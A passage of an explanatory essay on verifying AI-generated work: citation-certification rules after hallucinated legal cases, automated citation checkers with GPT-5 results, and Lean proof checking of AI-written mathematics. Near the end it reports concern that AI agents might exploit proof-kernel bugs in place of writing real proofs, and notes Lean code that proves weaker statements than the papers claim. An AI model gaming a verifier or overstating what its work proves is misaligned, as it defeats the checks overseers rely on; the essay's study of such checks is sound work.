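However, supporters of any remedy can explain away a failure by claiming that people did not really use it. Nobody observed the Ontario operations, so we can't test Leape's explanation directly. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with, and some hospitals may already have been doing most of what was on the list. Leape's explanation has some support from Norway, where Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments in a random order and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

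The checklist may work well when teams use it properly, but Ontario's experience is a warning that teams may do little more than report a check if that is all the rule requires.

### Rules that make lawyers certify their citations

Some courts have responded to hallucinated citations by making filers vouch for the citations they submit. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Three years later, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library.

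Such a rule should help most where people don't know that AI invents cases. Princeton CITP points out that the instructions courts give to people without lawyers don't cover hallucinations or the penalties for filing them. Lawyers would learn less from a certificate because they already vouch for a filing by signing it. In the Kansas case, the citations went unchecked despite five signatures.

No study seems to have compared courts with and without a certification rule, and better AI models may explain the fall in Charlotin's count during 2026.

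The evidence on penalties is also weak. According to Princeton CITP, a federal judge in Indiana wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Charlotin's figures show 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 940 in all earlier years. However, far more people were using AI by then, and there might have been even more cases without penalties.

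Courts could require evidence of the check instead of a promise, such as a link to each decision in a public database. Copies would not be enough. When the court in *Mata* ordered the passenger's lawyers to supply the decisions they had cited, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had invented.

### Automatic citation checkers

A court could also run the check itself. The Princeton researchers planted five kinds of citation error in excerpts from legal briefs, most of which were filed between 2012 and 2021. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught 82.8% of the errors.

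| Planted error | Caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation belongs to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

GPT-5 missed most of the wrong page numbers because free databases often leave out the official numbering. It also found more than ten genuine mistakes that the lawyers who wrote the briefs had overlooked. The model dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

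The researchers' summary does not give a false-alarm rate, which would matter a lot to a court. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of sound citations, 18% of honest briefs with 20 citations would have at least one citation flagged, and a clerk would have to look at each of those briefs.

Checking whether a later court has overturned a decision requires a different tool. Lawyers use paid services called citators for this, and Hicks reports that Free Law Project is building a free one.

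The timing of a software check also matters. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two ways of giving models access to a database of scientific references. The regression rate, meaning the share of changes or attempted corrections that went wrong, was 4.8% when models used the database while writing their references and 0.8% when checking was a separate step afterwards. The separate step also corrected more errors.

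A lawyer can skip running a citation checker as easily as they can skip looking up a case. If the court runs the checker on every filing, whether citations get checked no longer depends on the lawyer. Princeton CITP suggests this kind of screening at or before filing. Anthropic made a similar change when it let a classifier approve commands instead of the user.

### Proofs that a computer checks

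Mathematicians have gone furthest in automating checks. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where researchers cannot personally verify every result they rely on. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, is one way around this. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof as computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones, just as thoroughly however many proofs it has already checked.

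Translating a proof into Lean used to take so much work that few mathematicians did it. AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers this way, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows that such checks are useful but leave some work to people. An unreleased model had written the manuscripts, which reported progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised another 14, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

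About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, as *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign. But all three withdrawals trace back to a single error, which had about a 55% chance of falling in a manuscript without code even if including code made no difference. The withdrawals are therefore little evidence of how much more reliable the manuscripts with code are.

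The kernel checks that the code proves the statement written in it, but a person still has to read that statement and decide whether it is the theorem the paper claims. Xena gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement is about natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

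That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous, since the kernel will accept its proof. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

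Comparing the two statements is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, and takes far less work than checking the proof, but there are exceptions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. Reading them at a minute per line would take about 93 hours. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases in the theorem. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

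Someone also has to run the kernel. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer could not handle the 13 million lines of code. The author refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can have bugs of its own. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked to. In response, Breitner used AI to build con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it accepts only sound proofs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that users can now recheck their work with several independent kernels by typing one command. Con-leche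 checks Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

Mathematicians used con-leche in November, when they rushed to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's manuscripts got less attention. Five weeks after their release, Xena reported that nobody had yet systematically checked whether the Lean code for many of them compiled and stated the right theorem. The author had no reason to expect the papers to fail these checks, and nothing prevented people from doing them.
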